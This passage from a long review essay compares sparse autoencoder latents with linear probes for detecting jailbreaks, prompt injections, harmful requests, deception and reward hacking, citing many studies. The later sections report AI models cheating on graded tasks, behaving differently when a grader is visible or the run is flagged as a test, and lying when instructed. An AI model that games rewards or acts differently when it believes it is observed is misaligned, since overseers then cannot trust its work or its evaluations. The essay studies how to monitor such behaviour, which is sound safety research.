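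In *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?*, Rahman attributes a much larger gap to the same process. His 2026 benchmark, SAEGuardBench, compares eight detection methods on six datasets and four models. The table gives his AUROCs.

| Model | Raw activations | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.949 | 0.712 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.867 | 0.477 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.922 | 0.709 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.000 | 0.949 |

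Rahman reports that the gap persisted across layers and with wider SAEs and nonlinear classifiers. When he combined latents with raw activations, performance returned to 88–106% of the level with raw activations alone, which fits his view that the SAE discards part of the signal. One of the main directions he associates with safety accounted for 13% of the variance in the reconstruction but 58% of the variance in the reconstruction error.

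The work is a preprint by a single author, and the result for Llama 3.1 8B looks suspicious. An AUROC of 0.477 is slightly worse than random scoring. If it is accurate, the latents carry almost no usable signal about jailbreaks, yet Fomin's SAE probe reached 0.838 on the same model, on datasets it hadn't trained on. The two evaluations used different data, but a fault in the setup, such as an SAE that didn't match the model, seems more likely than a complete loss of the signal. The benchmark is therefore better evidence for the direction of DeepMind's result than for the size of the gap.

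Rahman recommends using a linear probe for detection and SAE latents only to explain its alarms. His probe had an AUROC of 0.957 on jailbreak datasets held out from training, and for 98% of harmful prompts, at least one of the ten most active latents had a safety-related label. The 98% figure doesn't show whether these labels would help a reviewer recognise false alarms, because they may also be common on harmless prompts. The explanation could also be wrong, because the probe may have reacted to information the SAE discarded.

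### Where latents did better

The biology study by Bricken and colleagues contains some of the best evidence for latents, though they ask readers to treat it as they would preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. They trained classifiers on synthetic prompts and tested them on other synthetic sets and on one called "human". They used a small 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet, whose SAE had a million latents.

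Latents slightly outperformed raw activations on the synthetic sets, but only when the researchers took each latent's maximum over the prompt. On the "human" set, using the last token worked better than taking the maximum for the smaller model, and raw activations did slightly better than latents for Claude 3 Sonnet. Taking the maximum gives the classifier about 100 times as many active latents per prompt, which the researchers thought might have led it to overfit the synthetic data.

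Latents had the clearest advantage on synthetic prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in formats such as base64, which rewrites text as a string of letters and digits. The classifier on latents had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the classifier on raw activations, a wider gap than on the untranslated prompts. In one case, the raw-activation classifier changed its label for a harmless question about recovering from pneumonia when the question was written in shorthand, while the classifier on latents labelled both versions correctly.

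This result supports the opposite conclusion from DeepMind's, but the two studies tested different kinds of shift. Translation changes nearly every token but leaves the request the same, so latents that respond to a subject in any language should still fire. DeepMind's jailbreaks changed how the request was presented, and its harmless tasks changed what the user wanted done with the same text. A latent for a dangerous subject can't be used to distinguish a request for help from a request to process a text about that subject.

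The SAE in the translation test was also trained on a mixture that was 90% biology data. Building this mixture required no labels for individual prompts, but someone had to choose the subject in advance. Oversampling biology improved results on every set except "human". Doing the same for every kind of harm would require either several SAEs or a carefully balanced training mixture.

In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a broader advantage for latents. They used Gemma Scope SAEs on three Gemma 2 models to detect jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic text in five languages. They summed each latent's values over all tokens and converted sums above 1 to 1 and the rest to 0. A classifier trained on these binary values often beat both word counts and a linear probe. On multilingual toxicity, its F1 was 0.85 to 0.90,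 compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for the probe.

However, the linear probe received only the activation at the last token, while the classifier on latents received information from every token. If a long message contains one insult near the beginning, the sum will include the latents that fired on it. The last token's activation will include information about the insult only if the model carried it forward. Gallifant and colleagues therefore changed both the type of features and the tokens they came from, so we can't tell from their results how much of the advantage came from the SAE.

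A fairer comparison would let the linear probe use every token too, for example by scoring each token and taking the maximum. Taking the maximum of each raw coordinate is a poor substitute, because a coordinate mixes many concepts and can be large for unrelated reasons. Smith and colleagues tried maxima over the prompt and found only a small benefit. They suspect that Gemma gathers the relevant information at the token that ends the user's message. They also note that *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) studied 113 datasets, and that pooled latents did not consistently beat probes that learn which tokens to weight.

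Gallifant and colleagues evaluated their classifiers by cross-validation, where the training and test examples come from the same dataset, and left tests on new kinds of data for later work. They did test transfer between languages, and F1 fell by 15–20% when they applied a classifier trained on English to another language. Across the transfer tests, classifiers that used the full set of latents reached the highest scores but varied a lot, while those that used a short list of latents did better on average. A developer who can't check every language in advance might reasonably prefer the short list because its results are steadier.

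Both detectors in Fomin's comparison read the last token of the user's message, which avoids the problem of unequal token access. Many of his prompts are prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in e-mails, web pages or other material to take control of an AI agent. He trained on all but one of his datasets, tested on the remaining one, and repeated this for each dataset in turn.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.912 over all the left-out datasets, compared with 0.838 for the SAE probe. The linear probe also had a higher average accuracy, 81.8% compared with 74.5%. The two detectors used different layers, but this doesn't explain the gap, because a linear probe on the SAE's layer had an accuracy of 82.3%.

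Most of the gap in accuracy comes from one dataset, BIPIA, a set of 15,000 mostly malicious prompts with instructions hidden in e-mails, code and tables. The linear probe classified 63.1% of these prompts correctly and the SAE probe only 26.1%, which accounts for about 5.3 of the 7.3 percentage points between them. The SAE probe was more accurate on nine of the 17 datasets, often by a small margin. A developer might therefore see no disadvantage in using latents until attacks like those in BIPIA occurred.

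On Gemma 3 27B, the SAE probe's accuracy at a fixed threshold was 76.2%, compared with 68.3% for the linear probe. The linear probe's AUROC on Gemma was 0.920, higher than on Llama, so it ranked prompts well but probably had a badly placed threshold, which a developer could have adjusted with some labelled traffic. The SAE probe may still have been better, but accuracy alone can't show that. On Llama 3.3 70B, the best linear probe was slightly more accurate, at 83.0% compared with 81.2% for the SAE probe.

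### Linear probes under the same scrutiny

Testing on datasets left out of training also showed how much ordinary cross-validation overstates the performance of linear probes. The table compares the AUROC from the two methods in Fomin's experiments.

| Model | Cross-validation | Left-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
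| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

This is probably partly because 11 of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts. A probe can classify those correctly by recognising which dataset a prompt came from, for instance by its e-mail formatting. This raises cross-validation scores because every dataset appears in both the training and test data. But the datasets that mix both kinds of prompt also had large gaps, so single-label datasets can't be the whole explanation.

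Using latents doesn't remove the risk that a detector will learn to recognize datasets instead of attacks. A classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from the latents 96.6% of the time, compared with 89.1% from the raw activations used by the linear probe. Fomin tried seven standard remedies on both kinds of detector, including giving datasets different weights and removing the directions that best identified the datasets. None changed average accuracy by more than two percentage points. Removing those directions made detection worse overall, probably because some of them also help to identify attacks.

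For plain harmful requests, the linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 69.7% at its default threshold and wrongly flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts. At those rates, it would catch about 70 of the 100 harmful conversations in the earlier example and raise about 68,000 false alarms. LlamaGuard, a separate text classifier that Meta trained specifically on such requests, caught 97.4% with a false-positive rate of 3.0%, but it did much worse than the probe on jailbreaks and on instructions hidden in other material. Even when a linear probe beats an SAE probe, a separate classifier can therefore be a better choice for a particular kind of harm.

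In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) found even larger failures. They trained linear classifiers on the last layer of seven models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, using harmless examples from Alpaca and harmful ones from one of two small collections. Accuracy was nearly always above 99% on new prompts from the same sources, but on other collections the classifiers caught between 0% and 31% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and between 0.4% and 43% of those in AdvBench.

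A badly placed threshold can't fully explain this. One classifier for Gemma 3 27B flagged none of the HarmBench requests but about 10% of the harmless prompts in the Dolly dataset. Lowering its threshold enough to catch the harmful requests would have produced even more false alarms.

Wang and colleagues tested what the classifiers had learned by having GPT-4o replace the dangerous parts of harmful requests with harmless ones while keeping the grammar. The classifiers still flagged 63–92% of the rewritten requests. When GPT-4o expressed the same harmless content in other sentence forms, the classifiers correctly accepted 83–100%. They also flagged 40–80% of a set of safe prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases was usually above 95% accurate on familiar data, so high accuracy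 there is weak evidence that a probe has learned to recognise harm.

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether requests were harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96% of the time. The researchers conclude that the models can recognise harm but that the probes fail to use this ability. However, asking the question changes what a model computes, so the answer may not have been present in a simple form in the activations that the probes read.

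Differences in training data most likely explain why DeepMind's linear probe scored 0.999 under shift while Wang and colleagues' probes failed. Smith and colleagues corrected formatting differences and included dangerous-looking text in harmless tasks, so their probe couldn't succeed by sentence form or alarming words alone. Wang and colleagues' training data had no harmless examples with dangerous-looking text, and one of their two harmful collections, ForbiddenQuestions, probably consists of questions, judging by its name. HarmBench mostly contains instructions, which would have looked more like the harmless examples from Alpaca. Layer choice probably mattered less, since Wang and colleagues found similar failures at the first, middle and last layers.

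DeepMind's test was probably also easier, because DeepMind trained on HarmBench and drew some of its shifted prompts from AdvBench. Fomin found that these two collections lie close together in activation space. His linear probe caught 91% of AdvBench prompts when its training data included HarmBench, but only 43% of HarmBench prompts when its training data included AdvBench. When he left both collections out of the training data, average recall on the two fell from 71% to 45%.

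The earlier argument that a linear probe should keep working on unfamiliar kinds of harm assumed that the model represents all harm along one shared direction. The drop to 45% suggests that this is only partly true, or that the probe failed to find that direction. Fomin ran this last test only on raw activations, so it doesn't show whether an SAE probe's score would have dropped more.

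## Comparisons across many classification tasks

DeepMind's harmful-intent test covered a single concept, and which detector did better depended on the model, the tokens and the training examples. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, ICML 2025) tested whether latents help classifiers in general, using 113 datasets. The two studies aren't fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

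### Adding SAE probes to a developer's toolkit

Each dataset pairs texts with answers to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence follows from another, or whether an athlete plays basketball. A few of the tasks are close to a safety monitor's work, including detecting toxic comments and hate speech. The classifiers take as input the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Kantamneni and colleagues repeated most of the tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

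Each k-sparse SAE probe used 16 or 128 latents from a dictionary of about 16,000, 131,000 or a million, making six probes in all. For each dictionary size, the researchers used the SAE with the highest L0 available. A preliminary comparison had shown that a higher L0 gave better probes and that dictionary size hardly mattered. They compared the six probes with five methods that used raw activations: logistic regression (a linear probe), logistic regression on the main directions of variation, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

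The researchers tested whether SAE probes would help a developer who already had the five baseline methods. For each dataset, they trained the baselines, chose the one with the highest AUROC on validation data, and recorded its AUROC on separate test data. They then repeated the process with the SAE probes added to the candidates. The difference between the two test scores is the gain from adding SAE probes.

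Choosing between probes on validation data matters because the best of several test scores is partly due to luck. Suppose an SAE probe and a linear probe both have a true AUROC of 0.80, and chance independently shifts each test score by about 0.02. A developer who reports the higher of the two test scores will get about 0.81 on average, so the SAE probe will seem to add about 0.01 purely by chance.

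The procedure may put SAE probes at a slight disadvantage, because any of the six extra candidates could be a poor probe that scores well on validation by chance. But the researchers also directly compared the best SAE probe with the best baseline, and the SAE probe still did worse on average.

### Ordinary and difficult conditions

With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUROC fell slightly. The paper gives the size of the fall only in a graph, but it was bound to be small. A drop of 0.01 on each of those 14 datasets would lower the average over all 113 by only about 0.001.

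This didn't surprise the researchers, because an SAE discards some information and a linear probe does well when it has plenty of good data. They expected a short list of meaningful latents to help when the data were poor, so they tried four harder conditions.

| Condition | Range tested | Comparison | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few examples | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Toolkit with and without SAE probes | No average gain |
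| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | Toolkit with and without SAE probes | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | 0% to 50% of labels flipped | One SAE probe and logistic regression | No average gain |
| Shifted data | 8 datasets with altered test texts | One SAE probe and logistic regression | Often worse |

In the last two conditions the validation data no longer resemble the test data, so the researchers dropped the selection step and compared one SAE probe with logistic regression. On Llama 3.1 8B, SAE probes did well on a few datasets but again showed no average gain in the first three conditions. The researchers didn't repeat the fourth condition on this model.

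The condition with few examples matters most for safety, because examples of real misconduct are scarce. With so few examples, many methods get a perfect validation score, and the researchers broke these ties in favour of the SAE probe. The procedure therefore often chose SAE probes, but average performance still didn't improve. The imbalance test is less informative about monitoring, because its rarest class made up 5% of examples, 500 times the share of harmful conversations in the earlier million-conversation example.

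For the shifted data, the researchers translated some test texts, altered the names of historical figures or replaced them with cartoon characters, and used two existing collections of unusually hard examples. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent did this almost perfectly on English sentences, with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored 0.64 on French ones. When the researchers had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages, the latent fired most strongly on the English version and not at all on the French one.

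This looks like splitting by language. If the dictionary has a separate latent for the French phrase, a classifier trained on English examples gives it no weight, as with the nerve-agent latent earlier. Latents did better than raw activations after translation in the biology study by Bricken and colleagues, where the classifier could use any latent that responded to the subject.

The researchers also tried a small version of the test that Marks had called fairer, in which someone chooses latents by their meaning. In place of a person, they used OpenAI's language model o1. For three of the shifted tasks, o1 ranked the eight top latents by how relevant their descriptions were, and the researchers dropped the lowest-ranked ones. This raised the AUROC by 0.024 on "living room" and by 0.052 on another task, but it didn't help on the third. The gains were much smaller than the loss from the shift.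 The descriptions were also a poor guide to how well a latent would perform. The latent that o1 ranked last for "living room", described as responding to laboratory equipment, had a slightly higher AUROC on the French sentences than the one it ranked first.

The researchers compared eight SAE designs on Gemma 2 2B, from the original ReLU design to Matryoshka SAEs. Later designs did slightly better on average, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. A design that reduces absorption on a benchmark may therefore not produce a better classifier.

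### How early gains disappeared

In an early blog post, Kantamneni and Engels reported that SAE probes had their greatest advantage when training examples were scarce. However, they had chosen the SAE for those experiments by how often it beat the baselines on test data, which biased the comparison in the SAE's favour. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they call their later results "substantially more negative" and describe three promising findings that weakened when they tried harder to match them without an SAE.

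The first was an apparent advantage on very noisy datasets, but it depended on taking the best test score. When the researchers chose methods by validation score, they couldn't reliably predict whether the SAE probe or the baseline would do better.

Sparse autoencoder latents also helped reveal faults in the datasets. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, the best latent fired mainly on full stops, which led the researchers to notice that the AI texts usually ended with a full stop and the human ones often with a space. They later ran the ordinary linear probe over millions of tokens of general text and found that it also responded most strongly to punctuation. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one latent fired on many sentences that the dataset wrongly labelled grammatical, and the linear probe found such sentences as well.

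The researchers had three language models judge the grammar of 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority disagreed with the dataset's labels on 25% of them. On the sentences with wrong labels, the single latent for grammar was much more accurate than the linear probe, which had learned from similar errors. But the two were about equally accurate overall, so the latent must have been less accurate on the sentences with correct labels.

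Subhash and Josh still consider this kind of investigation the best case for SAEs. Websites already show what each latent responds to, which made the work much easier. They also think the linear-probe method could miss a fault that was only the second or third strongest pattern in the data. But the descriptions can mislead here too. One latent identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its description was about researchers and scientific authors, so a reviewer would probably have dismissed it as irrelevant.

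The third finding came from using every token instead of only the last. When the researchers took each latent's maximum over the text, SAE probes beat the last-token baseline on 19.6% of the datasets in this experiment, up from 2.2%. But the pooled probes had access to more of the text than the baseline did. The researchers therefore trained an attention probe, which also reads every token and learns which ones to weight:

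score = Σ_t a_t (v·h_t), with a_t = exp(q·h_t) / Σ_s exp(q·h_s)

The vector v determines what the probe detects, as in a linear probe, and q determines how much each token counts. If q·h is 5 on one token and 0 on 99 others, that one token gets 60% of the total weight. The attention probe can therefore respond to one insult in a long message without relying on the maximum of a noisy score. When the baselines included attention probes, the share of datasets on which SAE probes beat the baselines fell to 8.7%.

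These percentages represent very few datasets. The researchers mention a random sample of 60, but the three percentages match 1, 9 and 4 datasets out of 46. The result is good evidence that the first comparison was unfair, but weaker evidence of how often pooled latents help.

### Would a perfect SAE have done better?

A commenter on Subhash and Josh's post argued that even an SAE that had found every concept in the model might lose this comparison, partly because the researchers used the same layer for every task. If the model represents a concept with one or two directions at layer 12 but only indirectly at layer 20, a probe limited to a few latents at layer 20 will do badly. A linear probe there can still do fairly well by combining hundreds of weak signals.

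The researchers also picked layer 20 because it gave the best results with the baselines, so the choice of layer wasn't neutral. Someone replying to the comment accepted that using a single layer somewhat favours the baselines but expected it to make little difference. The commenter suggested testing this by trying each method at several layers and using validation data to choose between them.

The commenter also pointed out that the model may not represent some concepts along a direction at any layer, and that others may have too many parts for a short list of latents to cover. The results offer some support for the second point, since performance on almost every dataset kept improving as the probes used more latents. These arguments could explain why SAE probes do worse even if the SAEs didn't learn the wrong concepts. They don't make SAE probes better monitors, because a developer who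 wants to detect a concept made of many parts would still do better with a linear probe.

The broader objection is that SAEs are mainly for helping researchers discover concepts and trace how a model computes its answers, not for supervised classification. According to the reply, the results do mean little to someone who only wants discovery, but SAEs may faithfully capture the model's own concepts and still miss the ones people care about, which would make them much less useful in practice. Kantamneni and colleagues concede in the paper that even the model's true concepts might give a probe only a mild advantage.

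### Detecting a latent's own concept

The 113 datasets came from outside sources, so the dictionaries may have had no close match for many of the concepts. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used a set more favourable to SAEs, taking 500 concepts from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept had a latent that supposedly detected it. AxBench also tests steering (changing a model's output by altering its activations), but the detection results are separate.

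For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote texts that included it. The training set had 144 examples, half of them positive. The test set had about 72, including texts that used a related word in a different sense. The table shows the average AUROC over two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Language model asked to rate the text | 0.929 |
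| Latent that best fits the training examples | 0.917 |
| Word counts | 0.914 |
| Latent whose description matches the concept | 0.695 |

The last row is the one-latent monitor described earlier. A latent would score 0.695 if it fired on 39% of the positive texts and none of the others, because texts where it stays at zero count as ties. A latent with a completely wrong description would score about 0.5. The average probably reflects a mix of latents that missed many positive texts, latents with wrong descriptions, and some latents that worked well.

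Choosing the latent by its performance on the training examples closed about 90% of the gap to the best detector. The descriptions of the latents therefore seem to cause most of the problem, and Wu and colleagues accept that limitations in the automatic labelling explain at least part of the poor result. But choosing a latent this way requires labelled examples, and a developer who has them could use the difference in means, which did slightly better.

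Two properties of the data limit what the scores show about harmful requests. Word counts did almost as well as the best latent, so many of the concepts must be easy to recognise from vocabulary. Also, GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and the Gemma model under test wrote the negative training examples, so any detector fitted to them could partly learn to distinguish the two writers. This shortcut fails on the test texts with misleading words, because GPT-4o-mini wrote those too, but they made up only part of the test set. The latent chosen by its description couldn't benefit from the shortcut, so its disadvantage may be smaller than it appears in the table.

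Harm is much rarer than the positives in this test, so Wu and colleagues also added 3,600 negative examples, which reduced the share of positives to about 1%. The ranking of the methods hardly changed. Sparse latents still did poorly, though one might have expected them to do relatively better here because they are inactive on most text.

### A reply about steering

Jørgensen and Hansen partly rebutted AxBench in *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026). They replaced the automatic descriptions with labels based on the tags users had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For each latent and tag, they measured how well the latent's firing predicted the tag, and kept the 50 best pairs that passed further checks. Steering with these latents worked nearly as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but not as well as prompting the model.

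This doesn't change AxBench's detection scores. In AxBench, choosing latents by labelled examples raised their detection AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered their steering score, from 0.165 to 0.157 on a scale from 0 to 2. Success at steering is therefore weak evidence of success at detection. Jørgensen and Hansen also kept only the best matches between concepts and latents, but a developer who needs to detect requests about nerve agents can't switch to another concept that has a good latent.

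The reply strengthens the case that automatic descriptions understate what SAEs can do, and its matching method could help a developer choose latents. When ranking the pairs, Jørgensen and Hansen weighted false alarms as if each tag appeared on one post in 1,000. For a tag that appears on 1% of posts, each false alarm therefore counts about ten times as much as in an ordinary F1 score. A safety monitor's test scores need a similar correction, because test sets usually contain a much higher proportion of harmful examples than real traffic does.

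### The same accuracy from a smaller detector

Mallagundla and Patel found a more modest advantage for latents. Their monitor, TopicScope, distinguishes seven business topics token by token. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote 10,000 conversations for training and testing, most covering several topics, and marked where each topic began and ended. The researchers trained three kinds of small sequence model, once on latents and once on raw activations from the same ten layers.

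They tried several ways of choosing 150 of the 16,384 latents at each layer. One keeps the latents with the largest total activation and needs no labels. Another, the F-statistic, uses the topic labels to find latents whose average activation differs most between topics, relative to how much it varies within a topic. A third keeps each token's strongest latents. The table shows the results for Gemma 3 4B. The column headings name the three sequence models, and macro-F1 is the F1 averaged equally over the seven topics, as a percentage.

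| Input | GRU | ConvNeXt | Transformer | Detector parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latents with largest total activation | 87.4 | 92.4 | 91.8 | 1.4–3.6 million |
| Latents chosen by F-statistic | 96.4 | 95.5 | 95.0 | 1.4–3.6 million |
| Each token's strongest latents | 92.4 | 97.1 | 94.0 | 14.9–42.5 million |
| Raw activations | 96.3 | 97.5 | 94.9 | 7.6–20.7 million |

When SAE latents were selected using the labels, two of the three detectors trained on them matched their counterparts trained on raw activations, and the third, ConvNeXt, scored two points lower. On Gemma 3 1B, scores were between about 95.5 and 97 with either latents or raw activations as input. The SAE wasn't needed for accuracy, but it allowed a smaller detector.

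On the 4B model, the GRU scored nine points lower when its latents were chosen by total activation, which needs no labels, than when they were chosen by F-statistic. The gap was larger on replies that Gemma had written itself, where the detector assigned 69% of the tokens to a topic the user had asked about, compared with 95% using the F-statistic. Total activation favours latents that fire often or strongly, whatever they respond to. Each topic appeared in more than a third of the conversations. A latent for a rare harm would fire less often, so this method would be even less likely to select it.

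The saving in size is also smaller once the encoder is counted. To compute the 1,500 selected latents, the monitor needs their encoder rows, which add 3.84 million parameters on the 4B model. This brings the total to 5.2–7.4 million, compared with 7.6–20.7 million for monitors that use raw activations. The encoder rows get longer as the language model gets wider, while the detector stays the same size. All these monitors are tiny compared with the four-billion-parameter model.

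It's also unclear how much of the saving requires an SAE. The detector is smaller because its input has 1,500 numbers per token instead of 25,600. The comparison doesn't include other ways of compressing raw activations to 1,500 numbers, or a plain linear classifier, which would need only about 180,000 weights for seven topics even on the full input.

Mallagundla and Patel tested only the detectors that used latents on altered text. Reordering passages, removing a topic or inserting jokes and small talk lowered macro-F1 by at most 5 points. The detectors had no category for text outside the seven topics, so they mostly labelled the insertions as general news. In some versions, a detector's confidence was about as high on the insertions as on the real text. Detectors that used raw activations weren't given the same tests, so these results can't show whether latents make a monitor more robust.

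Before running the comparison, Mallagundla and Patel noted Goodfire's advice not to use an SAE when the developer already knows which concept to detect. The tie in accuracy fits that advice, but they also cite a deployment at Rakuten in which SAE probes transferred to real traffic better than other probes did.

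## Detecting deception and reward hacking by the model itself

A person can usually tell by reading a text whether it is a harmful request or a passage about finance. Misconduct by the model is harder to label because the same false answer can be a lie or an honest mistake. It is a lie only if the model represents the answer as false and gives it anyway. Reward hacking is similarly hard to label. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes it as pursuing a strategy that scores highly but isn't what the developers intended. A typical case is code that returns the expected answers to a few known tests without solving the problem.

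### What the labels record

Cheating is no longer rare in tests that make it possible. CheatBench, a benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, measures how often models take shortcuts. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 78% for Grok. There are far fewer cases from ordinary use in which someone has established what the model was doing. Researchers therefore usually train or prompt a model to misbehave, but this can fail. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit built in, but the group's first attempts to produce reward hacking through reinforcement learning didn't work.

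When researchers set up a model to misbehave, they often label its responses according to the setup rather than what the model did. If every lie in the data follows an instruction to lie, a detector can score perfectly by recognising the instruction. The model may also not lie when instructed to. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, told Gemma 2 9B to answer incorrectly when asked whether factual statements were true. The model answered "True" to 710 of 800 sampled statements, and 40% of its 800 answers were correct. If half the statements were true, it called nearly all the false ones true, as instructed, but also about four in five of the true ones. Labelling all 800 answers as lies would therefore be wrong for about 40% of them.

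Other set-ups give the model a hint that points to a wrong answer and count following it as cheating. *Steering RL Training* objects that such hints can make it unclear which instruction the model should follow, so following one isn't necessarily deliberate cheating.

A model trained to cheat may also do so only in certain contexts. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments its researchers could find. This model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, cheated on many graded tasks but still refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet unless the prompt mentioned grading and a grader was clearly visible. A detector trained on this model's misconduct could learn to detect visible graders and would then flag honest work on graded tasks too.

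Telling the model about the test can also change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task on which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 often cheated, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. But a drop this large would affect any monitor tested on staged misconduct, because the staged cases might differ from real ones in whether the model treats the situation as a test.

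Researchers can avoid some of these problems by collecting honest and dishonest answers to the same prompt, from the same model, with the same grader in view. The instruction and context then can't reveal the label, although someone still has to judge whether each answer is honest.

### Latents and raw activations on lies

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares deception detectors that use SAE latents with ones that use raw activations, with both inputs taken from a single layer about two-thirds of the way through Gemma 2 27B. Across most of the datasets and probe types, the average scores with latents were equal to or slightly below those with raw activations. The SAE apparently preserved the information needed to detect deception but didn't make it easier for the probes to use.

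The main exception was a setting called harm-pressure, in which other safety-related signals overlap with deception. Latents improved some individual probe scores there and seemed to help separate deception from the other signals. That would be useful, because a deception monitor that fires on every dangerous subject would raise many false alarms. But with several datasets and probes, latents would probably score better somewhere by chance, and the comparison covers only one layer of one model.

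### Scoring reward hacking token by token

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) built a monitor that uses SAE latents to score each token for reward hacking as the model generates it. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Falcon3 7B with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. They trained the control adapter on Alpaca, the collection of ordinary instructions mentioned earlier, and the hack adapter on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of answers that exploit how a task is scored.

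The monitor works in four steps:

1. On each of the model's last four layers, an SAE with 8,000 latents encodes the activation. The researchers trained these SAEs on activations from both adapters.
2. The monitor standardises the latents and compresses them to their main directions of variation.
3. For each layer, a logistic regression estimates the probability that the token came from the hack adapter.
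4. The monitor averages these probabilities over the tokens of the model's reasoning, or of the answer if there is no separate reasoning, and then over the four layers. It raises an alarm if the result is at least 0.5.

The researchers tested the monitor on other adapters, which were trained on mixtures of the two datasets and not used to build it. GPT-4o judged whether each answer gamed the evaluation. The table gives the monitor's F1 against those judgements when the models answered directly.

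| Share of reward-hacking examples in fine-tuning | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (control) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% (hack) | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

These high scores are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report how many answers the judge counted as hacks. If the judge counted 90% of an adapter's answers as hacks, a monitor that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.95. The control adapter should produce almost no hacks, so a perfect score on it mainly shows that the monitor raised no false alarms. Several values also repeat exactly, such as Falcon's 0.868 and 0.903, which suggests a small test set or an error in the table.

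A bigger problem is that the classifier learned to recognise an adapter. Every token the hack adapter wrote was labelled "hack", even in honest sentences. Both adapters answered the same prompts at test time, which rules out differences between prompts as an explanation, but they were trained on different datasets and probably wrote in different styles. The monitor's average score rose with the share of hacking data for Falcon and Llama, and less steadily for Qwen. It could have been detecting more hacks or a stronger trace of the fine-tuning data. Checking whether a single mixed adapter's hacked answers score higher than its honest ones could separate these explanations.

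The same doubt applies to Wilhelm and colleagues' conclusion that a monitor can often identify misaligned internal states well before the final answer. When the models reasoned before answering, Llama's scores started high and then declined, while Qwen's rose towards the end. Falcon's rose late for adapters with little hacking data and stayed more even for the others. A classifier that recognises the adapter could give a high score from the first token, before the model had done anything wrong.

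Asking for reasoning instead of direct answers raised the scores of the 5% and 10% adapters on Llama and Falcon, but the control adapter's scores stayed low. Wilhelm and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning can amplify misaligned computation, though they describe the evidence as correlational.

The researchers don't report results for a probe on raw activations, so their results don't show whether the SAE helped. Compressing the latents also makes them harder for a reviewer to interpret, because each main direction mixes many latents. Accuracy mostly improved as they kept more directions, up to 256, so a short readable list would probably have done worse.

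A diagnostic by Tiwari and colleagues suggests that an SAE can lose much of the signal that a deception probe uses. They applied an existing linear deception probe from Qwen3 8B to code, comparing correct solutions with ones that hard-coded the answers to visible tests. The probe's margin was 3.84 on raw activations but only 1.00 on the SAE's reconstruction, so 74% of the margin lay in the reconstruction error. When they removed the 50 latents that best accounted for the probe's reading, 33% of its predictions on the reconstruction changed, compared with 2% on the raw activations.

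Despite the smaller margin, the probe would still rank the solutions equally well if the spread among honest solutions shrank by the same factor. But the test with removed latents shows that the original probe relied mostly on information outside the dictionary, so a list of active latents would explain its alarms poorly.

*From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* applies activation-based scores of this kind to agents in two simulated environments, ALFWorld and WebShop. The reward hacking that adapters learned from School of Reward Hacks carried over to the agents' choice of actions, especially where the environment let them raise the score without doing the task. The paper concludes that activations alone aren't enough to limit this behaviour and that a monitor must also consider the agent's situation.

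### When checking the output is enough

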